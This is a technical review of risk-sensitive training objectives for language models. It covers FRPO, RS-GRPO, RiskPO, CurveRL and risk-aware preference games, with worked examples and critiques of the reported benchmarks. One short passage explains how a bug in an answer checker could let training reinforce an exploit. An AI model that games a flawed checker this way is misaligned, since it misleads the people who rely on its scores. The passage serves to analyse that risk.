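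Low rewards matter so much because later fine-tuning can make the responses that earn them more common. Suppose two policies both have an average reward of 2. The first always gives responses that score 2, while the second gives responses that score 3 two thirds of the time and 0 otherwise. If fine-tuning can shift each policy by a KL divergence of 0.1, the first policy's reward remains 2 because it has no lower-scoring responses that could become more common. The second policy's share of responses that score 0 can rise from 33% to 55%, which lowers its average reward to 1.35.

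This objective can also move a policy further from its reference. In the earlier three-response example, with $\lambda = \beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives the best response 99.8% of the time, compared with 84% under the mean. Sabbaghi and colleagues report that allowing a larger divergence from the reference helped FRPO find policies with more robust rewards.

The safety experiments used 7-billion-parameter models from Mistral and Qwen, trained on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts and then fine-tuned on general instructions or school mathematics. The models trained with FRPO kept refusing more harmful requests than those trained with GRPO. This was not because they learned less from the later data, since the two Mistral models scored 56.2 and 55.5 on GSM8K after fine-tuning on mathematics. FRPO's reduction in average reward appeared before fine-tuning had changed the models much,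 when the GRPO models had the higher safety reward. As fine-tuning went on, the FRPO models came to have the higher reward.

The clearest numbers come from a test of how well models retained mathematical skill. The models were trained on competition problems with GRPO or FRPO, then fine-tuned on 25,000 programming examples.

| $\lambda$ | MATH500 before | MATH500 after | MBPP+ (programming) after |
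|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (GRPO) | 73.0 | 42.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.1 | 73.0 | 44.5 | 62.2 |
| 0.25 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| 0.5 | 73.0 | 64.5 | 62.4 |
| 1 | 73.0 | 63.1 | 62.0 |
| 2 | 73.4 | 53.6 | 61.8 |
| 5 | 73.4 | 59.3 | 61.7 |
| 10 | 71.6 | 54.6 | 61.7 |

At $\lambda = 0.5$ the model kept 22 points more of its mathematical accuracy than the GRPO model, and it learned programming equally well. This is the strongest result in favour of a risk measure over the model's own rewards, and it came with almost no loss of original accuracy. The dip at $\lambda = 2$ is a reason for some caution. The averages are over three repeats of the later fine-tuning, so they do not measure variation in the original training.

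With right-or-wrong rewards, increasing the success rate on a prompt that the policy almost always solves raises this objective $e^\lambda$ times as much as the same increase on one it almost never solves. This factor is 1.6 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 148 at $\lambda = 5$. Taking the risk separately for each prompt therefore favours making easy prompts reliable, whereas RA-RLHF's pooled ranking favours hard prompts.

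Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest choosing $\lambda = \sqrt{2\rho}\,/\,\mathrm{sd}(r)$, where $\mathrm{sd}(r)$ is the standard deviation of the reward. This follows from keeping only the mean and variance terms of entropic risk. It correctly predicts that the best $\lambda$ would be about ten times larger for safety than for mathematics, because the safety rewards varied about a tenth as much. The values of $\lambda$ themselves are less well founded, because the researchers set $\rho$ to the divergence per token, between 0.02 and 0.3, while the derivation uses the total divergence over a response. For a response of 200 tokens, using the total would make $\lambda$ about 14 times as large. The rule seems more useful for transferring a setting between tasks than as a guarantee for a particular amount of later fine-tuning.

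### Choosing among finished responses

A developer can also leave the policy unchanged and apply the risk measure to its outputs. DARC does this by using entropic risk to choose among finished responses. A finished response is fixed, so the risk has to come from uncertainty about its quality, for example when people or reward models disagree.

Suppose five judges score two candidate responses. The first receives 3 from four judges and −1 from the fifth, for a mean of 2.2. The second receives 2 from all five. Choosing by the mean favours the first. The entropic score is

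$$-\frac1\lambda\log\Big(\frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5}e^{-\lambda r_j}\Big),$$

where $r_j$ is judge $j$'s score. The second response scores 2 at any $\lambda$. The first scores 2.06 at $\lambda = 0.1$, 1.90 at $\lambda = 0.2$ and 0.54 at $\lambda = 1$, so the choice changes between 0.1 and 0.2.

Selection of this kind avoids the second optimum, since it only has to compare a few numbers, and the developer can change $\lambda$ for each request without retraining. However, it requires generating and scoring several responses every time, and the scores from a few judges give only a rough estimate of the tail. It can also choose only from the responses the policy generates. If the policy fails on a prompt 5% of the time and the failures are independent, all four candidates will be failures about 6 times in a million. If it fails on that prompt every time, even the most cautious choice is a failure,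 and only a change to the policy or its instructions can help.

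## Why do some methods seek risk?

When a program can check answers, one good response among many is enough, and the failures use up only computing time. Some training methods for such tasks are therefore risk-seeking, giving extra weight to the best outcomes. Other methods for the same tasks are risk-averse, yet researchers using either kind report that their method makes the model explore more. They disagree mostly about which distribution "risk" refers to.

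### Checkable answers and GRPO

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on questions, usually in mathematics or programming, whose answers a program can check. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO, the usual algorithm, samples a group of responses to each question and gives response $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)},$$

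where the mean and standard deviation are over the group. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If one response in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong response gets −0.38. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the question provides no signal.

A policy trained with GRPO may stop exploring. Researchers call this entropy collapse, since entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over responses. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) describes how a model may solve some questions more often while concentrating its probability on wrong lines of reasoning for others.

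Average accuracy can hide this. A policy that solves every question half the time has the same accuracy as one that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. With eight attempts per question, the first policy solves 99.6% of them and the second still solves 50%. The usual measure of success over several attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence from Yue and colleagues that GRPO can reduce pass@k below the starting model's even when it raises single-attempt accuracy.

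### Risk-seeking GRPO

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, replace the average reward on each question with

$$\frac1b\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{b\,r(y)}\big], \qquad b>0,$$

and then take an ordinary mean over questions. This is entropic risk with the sign of the exponent reversed, so it lies between the mean reward and the maximum. Their method, RS-GRPO, changes only the advantage:

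$$A_i = \frac1b\left(\frac{e^{b r_i}}{\text{mean}(e^{b r})}-1\right).$$

These methods leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the table compares them with the plain difference from the mean reward, for groups of eight responses.

| Method | One correct: correct answer | One correct: each wrong answer | Seven correct: each correct answer | Seven correct: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
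| GRPO | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| Mean reward, not normalised | 0.875 | −0.125 | 0.125 | −0.875 |
| RS-GRPO, $b = 2$ | 1.55 | −0.22 | 0.06 | −0.42 |

On the hard question, both RS-GRPO advantages are 1.78 times those of the mean objective. On the easy question, both are 0.48 times as large. With rewards of 0 and 1, RS-GRPO therefore never changes which responses to a question training favours. It only changes how much each question counts. If $p$ is the pass rate, the probability of a correct answer, the objective for one question becomes

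$$\frac1b\log\big(1+(e^b-1)\,p\big).$$

This curve is steeper at low pass rates than at high ones. An improvement on a question the policy almost never solves counts $e^b$ times as much as the same improvement on one it almost always solves, or 7.4 times at $b = 2$. FRPO, the risk-averse method that protected models against later fine-tuning, weights improvements in the opposite way.

Jiang and colleagues instead attribute the benefit to how training starts. They argue that a pretrained model initially puts most of its probability on a few kinds of solution, and that training on the mean can trap it there. Suppose a policy gives a response with reward 0.6 in 90% of cases, one with reward 0 in 9%, and the best one, with reward 1, in 1%. The average reward is 0.55, so the 0.6 response and the best response both have positive advantages. But the 0.6 response is so common that training on the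 mean raises its score ten times as much as the best response's, and the best response becomes less likely. With $b = 8$, the 0.6 response gets a slightly negative advantage and the best response becomes more likely.

The researchers found this trap in a test problem with 100 possible actions, a best reward of 1.0 and a starting policy concentrated near a reward of 0.6. Training got stuck at 0.6 when $b$ was below 4 and reached 1.0 when $b$ was 4 or more. They also proved that beyond some value of $b$, each step brings less improvement.

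However, the trap needs a reward that is better than average but not the best. A checker that returns only 0 or 1 gives no such reward, so this argument doesn't explain the results on mathematics. Those results should come from the shift of weight towards hard questions.

### Results at one and at many attempts

Jiang and colleagues trained five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on six sets of competition problems. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for three of the models.

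| Model | Attempts | Before training | GRPO | RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1 | 6.7 | 21.4 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32 | 30.5 | 37.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1 | 4.9 | 26.6 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32 | 28.7 | 45.3 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 1 | 14.8 | 27.7 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 32 | 38.4 | 48.1 | 53.1 |

The gains at 32 attempts are larger and more consistent than those at one. Five of the six test sets have only 30 or 40 problems, and the results don't include the variation between training runs, so a difference of one or two points is weak evidence that one method is better. Two methods that optimise pass@k directly did better than RS-GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 32 attempts (51.0 and 49.8), but worse at one attempt (26.2 and 26.3).

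With more than 256 attempts, several GRPO models did worse than their starting models, while the RS-GRPO versions did better than those starting models. The exceptions were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where RS-GRPO beat GRPO but not the starting model. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the best policy was too far from the starting point in these cases.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Jiang and colleagues report that 8% of questions went from never being solved by the GRPO model to an accuracy of up to 40% with risk-seeking training, while 3% moved the other way. As the formula predicts, the losses were among questions that the GRPO model always solved. Accuracy fell from 100% to between 60% and 100% on 3% of questions, while 1% moved the other way. With larger values of $b$, the model solved more of the training questions at least once but its average reward rose more slowly, and the researchers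 chose $b = 2$. Changing $b$ during training, or setting it by the difficulty of the question, did not improve single-attempt accuracy.

### RiskPO

Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RiskPO*, blame the same problem on the same cause, the use of a mean, but recommend risk aversion. Their building block is range value-at-risk, the average reward between two quantiles. They combine two ranges, so that the worst fifth of scores counts 1.5 times, the middle three fifths count once and the best fifth doesn't count at all:

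$$1.5\int_0^{0.2}Q(u)\,du+\int_{0.2}^{0.8}Q(u)\,du,$$

where $Q(u)$ is the score at quantile $u$, counting from the bottom. This equals 0.1 times the mean of the worst 20% plus 0.8 times the mean of the worst 80%. Apart from its scale, it is therefore a mixture of two CVaRs.

A score of 0 or 1 on a single question has no useful quantiles, so Ren and colleagues add up the scores on a bundle of five questions. They sample ten responses to each question and shuffle them into ten bundles, each with one response per question. All five responses in a bundle get the same advantage, which depends on the bundle's total score.

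They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and tested it on six harder mathematics benchmarks with one attempt per problem. The table includes DAPO, an improved version of GRPO.

| Method | Average of six | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 59.8 |
| GRPO | 40.4 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 79.2 |
| DAPO | 43.9 | 26.6 | 30.0 | 78.2 |
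| RiskPO | 46.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 81.8 |

RiskPO's lead over DAPO amounts to two problems on one 30-problem AIME set and one problem on the other. On easier mathematics, programming and geometry, it led GRPO by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Its lead over GRPO grew with the number of attempts, up to the 16 the researchers tested.

Ren and colleagues' explanation concerns entropy. They show that after a small training step of size $\eta$, the policy's entropy on a question changes by about

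$$-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log\pi(y\mid x),\,A(y)\big).$$

Training concentrates the policy further if the responses with high advantages are already the likely ones. RiskPO gives no extra credit for scores in the top fifth, where the model tends to be confident and correct, so the covariance between likelihood and advantage should be smaller than when training on the mean reward. The proof assumes that the model is also confident on its worst scores because it repeats the same mistakes. This pattern roughly held in the paper's check across questions. But the theorem covers single responses to one question with continuous rewards, not bundles of 0/1 scores.

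They also trained a risk-seeking version that counted the best fifth 1.5 times and ignored the worst fifth. Its entropy fell sharply, and its accuracy on MATH rose from 52% to 54%, compared with 56% for the risk-averse version. They conclude from this that risk-seeking objectives make entropy collapse worse.

### What does each distribution range over?

RS-GRPO's distribution covers several answers to one question, so being risk-seeking means valuing rare successes, which occur on hard questions. RiskPO's distribution is supposed to cover performance on different questions, so being risk-averse means focusing on the questions the model answers badly. On this reading, both methods shift effort towards hard questions, even though one seeks risk and the other avoids it.

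The formulas support this for RS-GRPO but not for RiskPO. Suppose two policies answer the same two equally common questions. One has a pass rate of 0.5 on both, and the other has pass rates of 0.1 and 0.9.

| Objective | Pass rates 0.5 and 0.5 | Pass rates 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pass rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RS-GRPO, $b = 2$ | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| RiskPO's weights, applied to the questions' pass rates | 0.45 | 0.33 |
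| RiskPO's weights, applied to random bundles of five | 1.77 | 1.77 |

RS-GRPO favors the even policy, so a method that seeks risk over answers is averse to risk over questions. RiskPO's weights would also favor the even policy if they applied to pass rates, but RiskPO applies them to bundles of independently drawn questions, with one answer to each. Each answer in a random bundle is independently correct with probability 0.5, the average pass rate. The number of correct answers in a bundle therefore has the same binomial distribution under both policies, and any risk measure applied to it gives both policies the same value.

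The same problem appears in the gradient. Let $S$ be the score of the other four questions in the bundle. The expected update for a question with pass rate $p$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[A(S+1)-A(S)\big]\,\nabla p.$$

The factor in front depends on the other questions, not on $p$. Averaged over random bundles, this factor is the same for hard and easy questions, as it is under the unnormalised mean. Bundling gives nonzero advantages to the responses to a question even when all of them are wrong, which Ren and colleagues count as a benefit. But those advantages differ only because of how well the other questions in each bundle were answered. To favour hard questions, RiskPO would have to bundle questions of similar difficulty or several answers to the same question.

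RiskPO's better results then need another explanation. One candidate is that its advantages, as printed, are never positive. With thresholds of 2 and 3, a bundle that scores 3 or more gets an advantage of 0, one that scores 2 gets −1 and one that scores 0 gets −4. Subtracting a constant from every advantage doesn't change the average update, but with few samples it makes training lower the probability of whatever the policy has just produced, which spreads probability across other outputs. Jiang and colleagues saw entropy collapse quickly in a rival method whose advantages were never negative. RiskPO also differs from GRPO in how it limits the size of each update.

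Ren and colleagues report that RiskPO outperformed GRPO on the lower tail of scores during training, although their mean rewards were almost the same. Random bundles can't produce that difference, so the reported curves would have to reflect some other distribution, such as each question's average score. If so, RiskPO did help on hard questions, but its objective doesn't explain why.

The entropy formula does not imply that entropy will collapse under RS-GRPO. Training reduces entropy on easy questions, because correct answers are already likely, and increases it on questions where the model is confidently wrong. RS-GRPO gives less weight to the easy questions and more to the confidently wrong ones. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, entropy was indeed lowest at $b = 0$, the ordinary mean, although it did not rise steadily with $b$.

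### No weighting is best for every purpose

*CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts many of these methods into one form. With 0/1 rewards, each method multiplies the gradient of a question's pass rate $p$ by a weight $w(p)$. For GRPO with very large groups, the weight is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. For MaxRL, which maximises the average logarithm of the pass rate, it is $1/p$.

| Method | $p = 1/8$ | $p = 1/2$ | $p = 7/8$ |
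|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 3.02 | 2 | 3.02 |
| RS-GRPO, $b = 2$ | 1.78 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| MaxRL | 8 | 2 | 1.14 |

GRPO gives equally high weight to very easy and very hard questions, so much of its weight goes to questions that the policy already answers correctly almost every time. Sun and colleagues prove that the risk-seeking entropic objective approaches the mean as $b$ approaches 0, and that its relative weights approach MaxRL's as $b$ grows.

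They conclude that no utility function is best outside a specific design objective. The best weight for a question is the rate at which the chosen utility rises with that question's pass rate, so finding the best weights still requires choosing a utility. This is nearly true by definition, but it usefully corrects papers that present risk aversion or risk seeking as better in general. For example, a developer whose users see one answer has reason to care about pass@1, while one who can check a thousand answers has reason to care about pass@1000.

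Sun and colleagues' own method, CurveRL, weights a question by where its pass rate ranks among those in the last ten batches. The weight is $f(p)/F(p)$, where $F(p)$ is the share of recent questions with a pass rate of at most $p$ and $f$ is the density at $p$. Questions therefore count more if their pass rates are low-ranked or close to those of many other questions. The researchers call this emphasis on hard questions risk-seeking and say it suits designers who care about the tail. Ren and colleagues call the same emphasis risk-averse, so readers can tell little about what a method does from the label alone.

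On five mathematics benchmarks, CurveRL raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average pass@64 to 53.4%, compared with 48.7% for MaxRL, 43.7% for GRPO and 41.4% before training. With one attempt per problem, CurveRL, MaxRL and GRPO scored 26.7%, 26.4% and 25.1%. Sun and colleagues did not test RS-GRPO, so the results don't show whether ranking pass rates works better than choosing a good $b$.

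### Proofs and harmful outputs

The case for seeking risk is strongest when the goal is a single discovery. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) trains a model while it works on one problem, such as writing a faster program. Its entropic objective favours the maximum reward because only the best result matters. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) gives the rule for choosing $b$. The rule sets $b$ for each group of attempts so that the weights have a KL divergence of $\ln 2$ from equal weights, the same as if half of the attempts were dropped and the rest weighted equally. Even here, seeking more risk does not always increase exploration. *CURIO* (2026) warns that a large $b$ may discourage directions that score poorly now but could lead to better results later.

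A risk-seeking objective suits theorem proving when a computer can check the proofs. If a policy proves a theorem in one attempt out of 64, the developer can discard the other 63. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. The largest gains come from raising $p$ on theorems that the policy rarely proves.

A model that talks to the public has no such filter, since each person receives whatever response the policy produces. The probability that all of $k$ responses are harmless is $p^k$, where $p$ is now the probability of a harmless response. At $p = 0.99$, about ten in a thousand responses would be harmful, so raising $p$ would still help a lot. But RS-GRPO with $b = 2$ gives a prompt with this $p$ only 0.44 times the weight it has under the mean.

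With graded rewards, the objective can rank the more dangerous policy higher. Suppose one policy always earns 0.6, while another earns 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise. The second has the lower mean, but at $b = 2$ it scores 0.72 against 0.60. This ranking is right if the rewards measure progress on a proof and only a complete proof is useful, but wrong if a reward of 0 means instructions that injure someone. The risk-averse version with $\lambda = 2$ gives the second policy only 0.28.

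Training on checkable tasks also depends on the quality of the checker. If one response in eight passes only because of a bug in the checking program, RS-GRPO gives it an advantage of 1.55, compared with 0.875 under the mean objective, so training reinforces the exploit faster.

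## Do risk-sensitive preference games avoid the average cost?

Training for the tail normally raises the average training loss, though the increase can go unnoticed if a study measures something else. Horwitz and colleagues make the strongest claim to the contrary. They train a policy against itself in a preference game, apply a risk measure to its opponents, and report "robustness without a performance tax". Their claim is partly theoretical, about whether such a game is still practical to solve, and partly experimental, about what the trained models do.

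### A game in place of a reward

A reward model gives each response one number, so if it ranks A above B and B above C, it must also rank A above C. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that human preferences need not follow this rule. Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses in the orders A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Each group is consistent, but two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so no set of rewards fits all three majorities.

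*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the reward with a game. Two policies each generate a response to the same prompt, and a policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response. At a Nash equilibrium, neither policy can gain by changing on its own. In the example, the equilibrium policy gives A, B and C equally often, and no rival can win more than half of its comparisons against it.

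With the usual KL penalty, the first player's payoff becomes

$$P(\pi_1 \succ \pi_2) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

and the game has exactly one equilibrium, at which both players use the same policy:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(P(y\succ\pi^*)/\beta\big).$$

This is the IPO solution with the policy itself as the opponent. Economists call it a quantal response equilibrium because players choose better responses more often than worse ones, without always choosing the best one.

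Since both players end up with the same policy, a developer can halve the memory by storing one model and training it against itself. However, the model's opponent then changes as it learns. If the policy gives A more often, C becomes a better reply, then B, then A again, and training may cycle. Nash-MD, the algorithm from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, avoids this by playing against a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. The policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ steps. Extragradient methods take a trial step, then go back and take the real step against the trial policy. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves that mirror descent, which needs only one step per round, also converges with a suitable step size.

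### Scoring against the hardest opponents

The risk-sensitive game replaces the average win rate with the risk-adjusted score introduced earlier, with the policy's own responses as the opponents:

$$S_\pi(y) = 1 - \mathcal{R}_{y''\sim\pi}\big[P(y''\succ y)\big], \qquad \pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(S_{\pi^*}(y)/\beta\big).$$

CVaR with $a = 0.25$ scores a response against the quarter of the policy's own outputs that are hardest for it to beat. Entropic risk with $\lambda = 10$ gives an opposing response that wins 80% of the time about 400 times the weight of an equally common one that wins 20% of the time.

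With only two possible responses, risk sensitivity has no effect. Suppose people prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability $p$. Against response 1, response 1 wins with probability 0.5 and response 2 with probability $1-p$. Against response 2, they win with probabilities $p$ and 0.5. Response 1's win probability exceeds response 2's by $p - 0.5$ in both cases, so by translation invariance their scores also differ by $p - 0.5$ under any convex risk measure. In the running example of two annotator groups, the gap stays at 0.26.

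Adding a third response changes the result. In the next example, $\beta = 0.1$, the reference policy gives responses A, B and C equally often, and only the comparison between B and C is lopsided.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Share under the mean | Share under CVaR, $a = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 42% | 49.5% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 52% | 49.5% |
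| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5% | 0.9% |

B no longer gets credit for beating a weak rival, and the policy almost never chooses C, which one common rival beats easily. The CVaR policy wins 50.8% of comparisons against the policy trained on the mean. As with CVaR over rewards, the policy with the higher average also moves further from the reference (a KL divergence of 0.36 compared with 0.24), so a weaker KL penalty might have the same effect.

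The game protects against occasional catastrophic outputs less than its motivation suggests. It applies the risk measure to the opponent's responses, but each player still takes an ordinary mean over its own, so a policy whose responses all score 0.5 has almost the same value as one whose responses score 0.505 in 99% of cases and 0 in the rest.

### Why one policy can play both sides

In the ordinary game, the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total, and the usual argument for self-play relies on this. Applying a risk measure to the payoffs breaks this property. For a payoff of 0 or 1 and its negative, the paper gives CVaRs of 0 and −1. These values hold only up to $a = 0.5$, and at $a = 0.8$ they become 0.375 and −0.625. But their sum is below zero for every $a$ less than 1, whereas the two means add up to zero.

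Self-play still works because of translation invariance. Let $Y'$ be the opponent's response. If player 2's loss from giving $y$ is $P(Y'\succ y)$, player 1's loss from giving the same response is $-P(y\succ Y')$, and

$$\begin{aligned}
-P(y\succ Y') &= P(Y'\succ y) - 1,\\
\mathcal{R}\big[-P(y\succ Y')\big] &= \mathcal{R}\big[P(Y'\succ y)\big] - 1.
\end{aligned}$$

The two players' scores therefore differ by 1 for every response. Normalising the probabilities cancels this constant, so both players have the same best reply to any given opponent.

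This preserves symmetry rather than the constant-sum structure that Horwitz and colleagues say it preserves. Both players want to win and judge risk in the same way. If player 1's loss were its probability of losing, the two formulas would be identical from the start and the proof would need no axiom.

Symmetry can also fail when one player is cautious and the other optimistic, in which case a developer has to train two policies. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (2025) describes another case, in which a developer protects against gaps in offline data by assuming the worst about poorly tested comparisons. This pessimism breaks the symmetry that efficient preference-game algorithms rely on.

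### When self-play converges

Under the mean, the KL penalty is enough to make the game well behaved. When the policy shifts towards a response, the effects on the scores cancel out, so the shift does not reinforce itself. Under a risk measure they may not cancel. Let $\Lambda$ be the strongest such reinforcement across all policies:

$$\Lambda = \sup_{\pi}\;\sup_{\xi}\;\sum_y \xi_y\,\big(\text{rate of change of } S_\pi(y) \text{ as } \pi \text{ moves along } \xi\big),$$

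where $\xi$ is a shift in probabilities that has length 1 and sums to zero. Horwitz and colleagues call this the risk distortion, and their convergence condition is

$$\Lambda \le \beta/2.$$

When $\Lambda < \beta/2$, each extragradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the error by $1 - \eta(\beta - 2\Lambda)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\Lambda = 0.03$, the difference $\beta - 2\Lambda$ is 0.04, compared with 0.1 under the mean, so training takes about 2.5 times as many steps. At $\Lambda = \beta/2$ the guaranteed geometric rate disappears, and above that value training can cycle again.

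The condition also affects whether the equilibrium is unique. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2025), in *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics*, combined risk aversion with imperfect rationality to make equilibria easier to compute. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, describe the resulting equilibrium as unique and smooth. The preference-games paper states that its equilibrium is unique for every positive $\beta$ and every convex risk measure, but this is false, and the proof begins by assuming uniqueness.

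For example, suppose three responses form a cycle in which response 1 wins only 10% of comparisons against 2, 2 wins only 10% against 3, and 3 wins only 10% against 1. Let $a = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, and let the reference policy give the responses 50%, 21% and 29% of the time. If the policy equals the reference, the rival that beats each response has a share of at least 20%. That rival fills the tail, so all three scores are 0.1 and the policy is at an equilibrium. But a policy with shares of 64%, 17% and 19% is also an equilibrium. Response 2 is then too rare to fill the tail of response 1, so response 1's score rises to 0.17, which keeps response 2 rare. The outcome of training would therefore depend on the starting policy.

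Horwitz and colleagues also calculate how much risk aversion their condition allows. For entropic risk, the leading term of the limit is $\lambda \le 2\beta/s^2$, where $s$ is the largest possible gap between two responses' average win rates. For CVaR, the limit is $a \ge \Delta^2/(\Delta^2+\beta/2)$, where $\Delta$ is the largest gap between one response's win probabilities against different opponents. They state the last tightening step in the CVaR proof without deriving it. With $\beta = 0.1$ and both gaps equal to 0.5, the limits are $\lambda \le 0.8$ and $a \ge 0.83$. The experiments used $\lambda$ of 5 and 10 and $a$ of 0.25 and 0.125, which would satisfy the limits only with a much stronger KL penalty. The limits are sufficient but not necessary, and the paper reports that all its training runs were stable. But the theory assumes a separate adjustable number for each response, so it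 can't be used to justify the experimental results.

### The PKU-SafeRLHF experiment

The models all started from Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model with 2 billion parameters, after supervised fine-tuning on general instructions. Prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which annotators recorded which of two responses was more helpful and rated the harmfulness of each on three levels of severity. During training, the model played against itself, and a classifier called PairJudge compared the two sides' responses. Horwitz and colleagues used two algorithms, extragradient and online IPO (a form of mirror descent).

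For the evaluation, each policy played against eight opponents:

- the starting model at its normal sampling temperature and at four others, from 0.1, which makes it repetitive, to 3.0, which makes it close to random
- three public chat models, Qwen-1.5B, Qwen-7B and SmolLM2

A policy won a comparison only if PairJudge rated its response better and the Beaver cost model, which scores harmfulness, rated it safer. The test prompts fell into four strata: 100 random prompts, 100 on which the preference and safety labels conflict, 100 of the highest severity and 136 of the lowest.

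Two further models weighted the safe, low, medium and high severity groups in a fixed ratio of 1:2:4:8. Horwitz and colleagues call them group DRO, but no adversary changed the weights. The simpler model used only these weights, while the other added CVaR across the groups. On random prompts, both did a few points worse than the models trained with opponent risk. The simpler model is importance weighting, so its result provides little evidence about worst-group training.

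The next table gives the average win rate on the worst 12.5% of prompts for each model.

| Training | Random | Conflict | Highest severity | Lowest severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO, mean | 27.1 ± 12.3 | 33.8 ± 9.7 | 57.2 ± 5.7 | 50.8 ± 7.0 |
| IPO, entropic, $\lambda = 5$ | 30.8 ± 8.5 | 37.1 ± 8.6 | 54.8 ± 6.3 | 48.8 ± 6.3 |
| IPO, entropic, $\lambda = 10$ | 37.1 ± 9.5 | 40.3 ± 8.9 | 60.9 ± 4.8 | 53.6 ± 7.1 |
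| IPO, CVaR, $a = 0.25$ | 36.8 ± 9.1 | 37.2 ± 8.9 | 56.5 ± 5.6 | 49.4 ± 8.1 |
| IPO, CVaR, $a = 0.125$ | 30.8 ± 9.6 | 34.2 ± 9.0 | 56.8 ± 5.4 | 48.6 ± 8.7 |
| Extragradient, mean | 27.9 ± 8.3 | 32.4 ± 7.9 | 54.9 ± 5.2 | 41.2 ± 6.3 |
| Extragradient, entropic, $\lambda = 5$ | 36.8 ± 10.9 | 34.1 ± 7.0 | 57.2 ± 5.5 | 44.5 ± 6.7 |

Entropic training at $\lambda = 10$ scores best in every column and beats the IPO baseline by 10 points on random prompts. The other three risk-trained IPO models beat that baseline on random and conflict prompts but score slightly below it on both severity strata.

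The worst 25% of prompts show a similar pattern. Averaged over the four strata, the gains over the IPO baseline were 5.0 points for $\lambda = 10$, 2.0 for CVaR at 0.25, and between 0.2 and 0.7 for the other three models. Every model except the one trained at $\lambda = 10$ scored below the IPO baseline on low-severity prompts, by up to 4.7 points. The largest loss was for the extragradient model, which Horwitz and colleagues compared with the IPO baseline. It beat its own baseline on all four strata in the table above.

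The uncertainties are large. With 100 prompts, the worst 12.5% is about 12 prompts, and each model has its own worst 12. If the two estimates were independent, the uncertainty on the 10-point lead would be about 15.5. They aren't independent, because the models faced the same prompts, so a paired comparison would be more precise, but the table doesn't include one. It is also unclear from the table whether its ranges are standard deviations across runs or bootstrap intervals, both of which appear elsewhere in the paper. $\lambda = 10$ is the best of five settings, so a repeat of the experiment would probably find a smaller lead.

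### Risk or more opponents?

The baselines in the table also compared each response with only one sampled opponent per update, while the risk-trained models used eight. A risk measure needs several samples because with one sample it equals the mean. But using eight opponents would also reduce the random error in the target of a model trained on the mean, by a factor of about 2.8. The 10-point lead on random prompts therefore combines the effects of the risk measure and better estimates.

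The paper's appendix plots tail results for models trained on the mean with eight opponents. On random prompts, all the eight-opponent models did much better than the older single-opponent ones, and those trained with and without risk were "largely indistinguishable". The largest lead in the table is also on random prompts, so most of that lead probably comes from the number of opponents. On the conflict and high-severity prompts, the risk-trained models did better than the eight-opponent baselines. The plots are evidence that training with risk helps on harder prompts, but the text gives no numbers for the size of the benefit.

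The main text and appendix conflict on whether protection against risk lowers average performance. In the main text, the two leading risk-trained models match or exceed the eight-sample baseline against every opponent on random prompts, with safety gains of 1 to 3 points. In the appendix, the eight-sample baselines and the model with fixed severity weights have the highest average win rates on the same prompts, both for safety and for safety and preference combined. If the appendix is right, risk-sensitive training did lower the average somewhat. But a model that does at least as well against every opponent cannot have a lower average over those opponents, so both results can hold only if they cover different sets of opponents.

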